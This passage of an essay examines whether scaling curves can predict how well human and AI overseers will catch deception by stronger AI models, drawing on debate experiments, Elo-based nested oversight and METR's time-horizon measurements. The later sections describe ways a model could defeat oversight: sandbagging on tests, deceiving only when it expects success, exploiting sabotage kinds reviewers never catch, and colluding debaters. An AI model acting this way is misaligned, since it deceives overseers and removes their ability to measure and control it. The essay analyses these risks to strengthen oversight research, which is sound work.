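Here y might be a program's error rate and x the computation it uses. Without the last factor, this is an ordinary power law, in which y falls towards a limit, a, as x grows. The last factor adds a break at x = d, where the curve becomes steeper or shallower. The constant c₁ sets how much the slope changes, and f sets how gradually it changes.

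With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to smaller experiments and tested it on larger ones. It predicted better than four older formulas on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks. In six tests on recognising bird species, its typical error was 1% to 3%. Some predictions were for experiments more than ten times as large as any used in the fit. In the formula, x can also be the computation spent on a single answer and y an Elo rating, so it could describe how strength grows with a search budget.

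Another argument for extending the curves is that a rough estimate may be better than none. Engels and colleagues note that experts disagree enormously about the chance of powerful AI escaping human control. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has put it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton has put it high enough that loss of control would be the default outcome. They compare the problem to a story, probably apocryphal, in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test because he put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

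Extrapolation is more useful for ruling out an oversight method than for approving one, because a rough estimate can be enough when it is far from the acceptable failure rate. If a developer will accept one failure in 10,000 and the curve predicts one in ten, the developer can reject the method even if the prediction is 100 times too high. But a prediction of one failure in 20,000 is reassuring only if it is accurate to within a factor of two.

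### Two curves through the same points

A good fit within the measured range can leave the prediction outside it wide open. Suppose judges are right 69.4% of the time with 60 seconds, 72% with 90 and 74% with 120. These figures are invented, but the limits are those in the pilot by Parrish and colleagues. One curve that fits them is an exponential with a ceiling of 75%:

accuracy = 50 + 25 × (1 − e^(−t/40))

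Another is a logarithmic curve, which rises by 4.4 points every time the limit doubles and has no ceiling:

accuracy = 69.4 + 4.4 × log₂(t/60)

Both give percentages, with t in seconds.

| Time limit | Invented result | Exponential curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 69.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| 90 seconds | 72.0% | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| 120 seconds | 74.0% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 5 minutes | | 75.0% | 79.6% |
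| 1 hour | | 75.0% | 95.4% |

A company that trusted the exponential curve would see no reason to give reviewers more than five minutes, while one that trusted the logarithmic curve would give them an hour and expect them to be right 95% of the time. The logarithmic curve must eventually fail because it predicts accuracy above 100% after just over two hours, but actual accuracy could follow it for an hour and then level off.

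More data from the same range would hardly help tell the curves apart. At 90 seconds they differ by only 0.4 points, so distinguishing them would take about 100,000 judgments, or 2,500 hours of work. At one hour they differ by 20 points, and about 30 judgments would be enough. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore include a few very long time limits, even if that leaves fewer judgments at the short ones.

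The same problem affects attempts to estimate a ceiling from the early part of a curve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when a levelling-off curve is fitted to data from before the levelling off, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

A change of slope is even harder to predict. In the formula from Caballero and colleagues, setting c₁ = 1 and f = 0.1 gives a fairly sharp break. At half the value of x where the break occurs, the break lowers the error above its limit by about 0.01%, too little for any experiment to detect. At twice the break's value of x, it halves this error. In most of their tests, the data used for the fit already contained signs of the break.

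The reading experiments may contain a break like this, since nobody could have predicted the climb in accuracy from the flat stretch before it. Estimating a break also takes more data than most experiments on people can supply. The formula with one break has six constants, so a curve measured at only five time limits can't determine them.

### What a limit of zero leaves out

A judge given no time has to guess, and is right half the time when there are two options. A wider gap in ability can push accuracy below that, because a persuasive model can give the judge false reasons as well as leave the judge short of information. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, judges were right only 41.5% of the time. No time limit reproduces that result on a curve that starts at 50%, since an argument can't mislead a judge who has no time to read it.

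Falling below chance also changes which remedies work. If each of 11 judges is right 60% of the time and they err independently, their majority verdict is right 75% of the time. If each is right only 41.5% of the time, the majority is right 28% of the time, so adding judges makes the verdict less accurate. Reversing the verdicts would help, but a developer would need an answer key to know the judges were below chance, and one may not exist for a superhuman system's work.

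The Elo formula has a different floor, because it lets the overseer's chance of success fall to zero. On questions with two answers, a judge who suspects deception can ignore the arguments and toss a coin, which will be right half the time. How far accuracy falls below 50% therefore depends on how persuasive the model is and how suspicious the judge is, but neither kind of curve includes the judge's suspicion. Guessing doesn't offer this protection on other tasks, such as finding one hidden flaw in a long program, where a reviewer who guesses will almost never succeed.

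Short time limits also imitate only work that the judge could have checked with more time. That fits Shlegeris's argument that early gaps are mostly about cost, but a superhuman system might produce work that no person could check in a lifetime. The time curve for such work could be flat throughout, and a curve measured on easier work would not show this.

### Straight lines beyond the strongest model

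Engels and colleagues' predictions depend on assumptions that their 14 models couldn't test. They write that the real relation between general ability and skill at a game might be curved, and that they used straight lines for simplicity. Even if the relation is a straight line, a small error in its slope makes predictions less accurate the further the line is extended. If the estimated slope for opponents is off by half a game point per general point, the error is 137 game points across the 274 general points that the models covered. Another thousand general points would add 500 game points of error, which alone is enough to turn an even match into one that the overseer wins either 5% or 95% of the time, depending on the direction of the error.

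Plateaus could make the predicted win rates for overseers too low or too high. Suppose both sides gain one game point per general point, and an overseer wins half its games against an opponent of equal ability. The straight lines then predict that an overseer rated 1400 wins 9% of its games against an opponent rated 1800, but it would win 36% if opponents stopped improving at the game beyond a rating of 1500. Later in a chain, the lines predict that an overseer rated 1700 wins 36% of its games against the same opponent, but it would win 9% if overseers stopped improving at the game beyond a rating of 1400. Results from models rated below 1400 would be identical in every case.

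The nested-oversight figures are also calculated as if the steps were independent, and they come from models that researchers told to deceive. A model that chose for itself when to deceive could behave well until it met an overseer with a weakness it knew about. Oversight would then be much more likely to fail at that step than it is on average with overseers of the same rating.

Elo ratings have no fixed zero either, because only the differences between them matter. Jones could fix the scale in Hex by setting perfect play to zero, but oversight has no perfect player. He also notes that ratings can be useless in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one and loses to another. Oversight would have the same problem if one monitor caught hidden code but missed false quotations, while another did the reverse.

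Chatbot Arena is also limited as a measure of superhuman ability because visitors can reward only differences they notice. If two models' answers look equally good to them, the models will get about the same rating, even if one is far better at research or deception.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that AI ability has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Whether a line is straight then depends partly on the units. If 100 rating points at the top of the scale represent a larger improvement than 100 at the bottom, a line that is straight in rating points would bend when plotted against true ability. Predictions in rating points could still work, but only as long as the relation between the ratings and the game stayed the same.

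### Gradual and sudden failures

Some of these errors would show up gradually. If each new model slowed reviewers down a little more than the curve predicted, or if the overseers' line slowly flattened, the predictions would be further off each time. A developer who kept checking the predictions could stop relying on the curve before it was badly wrong.

Other failures might give no warning. Two AI debaters might start cooperating, or a model might discover a trick that works on every overseer in a chain. A smooth average can also hide abrupt differences between cases. METR's page on time horizons gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

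Oversight could follow the same pattern. Suppose reviewers always catch a third of the kinds of sabotage, never catch another third, and catch the remaining third half the time. A model that chose among them at random would be caught half the time. A model that had learned which kinds reviewers never catch would always succeed, so the reviewers' success rate could drop from 50% to zero between one model and the next without any change in the reviewers. Reporting the reviewers' success rate separately for each kind of sabotage would reveal the weakness, at least for the kinds that researchers had thought of.

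Rare failures are also hard to measure. If overseers succeed in all of n independent cases, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, and showing that it is no higher than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases. In a post about the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring the length of tasks a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. Fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty, since faulty tasks could make a perfect model appear to fail.

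### How METR's scale has held up

METR's time horizons are a scale based on human time that researchers have kept extending. In January 2026, METR wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it introduced the measure, to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in the November 2026 update and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

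Extending the trend soon looked too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she guessed 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40. By early March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

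The individual measurements became less certain as models approached the top of the task set. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) explained in a March analysis that the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of research tasks. Using other reasonable curves in place of the standard one changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 1.5.

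Occasional failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. A few careless mistakes by judges on easy cases could distort an oversight curve in the same way.

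By May, METR was warning that its old tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The new tasks extended the range but are expensive to make. A commenter quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicts that longer tasks will become exponentially harder to design and time, and less valid, partly because most human work lasting more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. METR also wrote in January that a three-year horizon has no settled meaning. It could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. None of METR's tasks included such feedback.

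METR's data are also a real example of the two-curve problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the results and finds that they match the past about equally well. Steady exponential growth reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. An accelerating curve reaches those horizons in November 2027 and December 2029, while a curve that levels off almost never reaches either.

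Growth rates have been more reliable than absolute levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Oversight researchers may likewise find it easier to learn how fast the success rate falls as the gap widens than how high it is at any particular gap, but safety decisions depend on the level.

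The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty hardly changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A tenfold cut in judges' time could likewise have very different effects depending on the original limit.

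Results on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For tasks completed 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks that need judgement are a particular problem. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Oversight matters most in practice when nobody can easily check the answers, but experiments on it need answers that someone can check.

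### Tests that researchers can run now

Researchers can test how far these curves hold without a superhuman model. They can fit a curve to older models, record its predictions for newer ones and then measure the newer ones. Arena's ratings now extend well beyond the models that Engels and colleagues used. If a curve predicts that an overseer will succeed 10% of the time and the true figure is 20%, about 85 games would usually be enough to detect the error.

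Repeating the exercise with different cut-offs would show how quickly the errors grow. A researcher could fit the curve to models rated below 1300, then predict results for models 50, 100 and 200 points above that. If the predictions miss by 3 percentage points at the shortest distance and 15 at the longest, extending the curve by 1,000 points would be hard to defend. The curve should also predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will give the same result as the last one.

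The choice of cases to hold out matters too. METR had grouped its tasks into 79 families of similar tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families for testing, so that no curve was tested on tasks closely resembling those it was fitted to. Oversight researchers could do the same with kinds of deception. A curve fitted to how well judges detect invented quotations and hidden code would then be tested on, for example, misleading statistics. This would be a harder test than new examples of familiar tricks, and a better guide to how well judges would detect tricks that a model invents itself.

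A different experiment would vary judges' time and the overseen model's strength together, which no published experiment has done over a wide range. It would show whether a stronger model only slows judges down or also lowers the highest accuracy they can reach, however long they have. Researchers might test whether going from 3 to 30 minutes raises accuracy by 10 percentage points less against a strong model than against a weak one. With accuracy around 70%, they would need about 660 judgments for each of the four combinations of time limit and model to detect that difference, or up to 725 hours of judging.

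With three models and three time limits, researchers could also hold back the results for the strongest model at the longest limit and try to predict them from the other eight combinations. A correct prediction would be the first direct evidence that the effects of time and ability combine in a regular way. Some of the models should be trained to win approval, because models that deceive only on request may deceive badly.

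METR has started collecting similar data with AI overseers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists scaling laws for automated monitors as a goal. In an experiment described in its February progress report, METR (2026) had AI agents work on a software task while some also pursued a different task, and had another model review their actions to flag the agents pursuing the second task. METR measured how detection depended on the relative strength of agent and monitor, and how much reading the agent's reasoning helped the monitor. Giving each monitor several reasoning budgets would test effort and ability together.

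### Models that choose when to deceive

A curve could pass all these tests and still fail with a model that behaves strategically. Predictions based on older models, which may deceive badly or only when asked, depend on the next model behaving in much the same way. A model that recognised a test could lose on purpose and deceive only when it expected to succeed. Judges would then appear more capable than they were. If developers used the curve to decide how much review each model needed, such a model would also have a reason to make judges appear more capable.

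Developers can respond by training copies of a model to defeat the overseers and plotting the best attack they find instead of the model's usual behaviour. With closed models, only the companies that own them can do this. The resulting curve would show what a model is able to do, whether or not it is inclined to. It would still overstate how well oversight works if the training failed to bring out the model's full ability. The further the model's abilities exceeded the developers', the less reliably they could judge whether the training had worked.

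Repeated testing limits the damage from a bad extrapolation only if oversight fails gradually and developers stop to measure it before each increase in ability. They can soon check a prediction 50 points ahead, but if they rely on one 1,000 points ahead, they are assuming without intermediate tests that judges won't meet a new kind of deception along the way.
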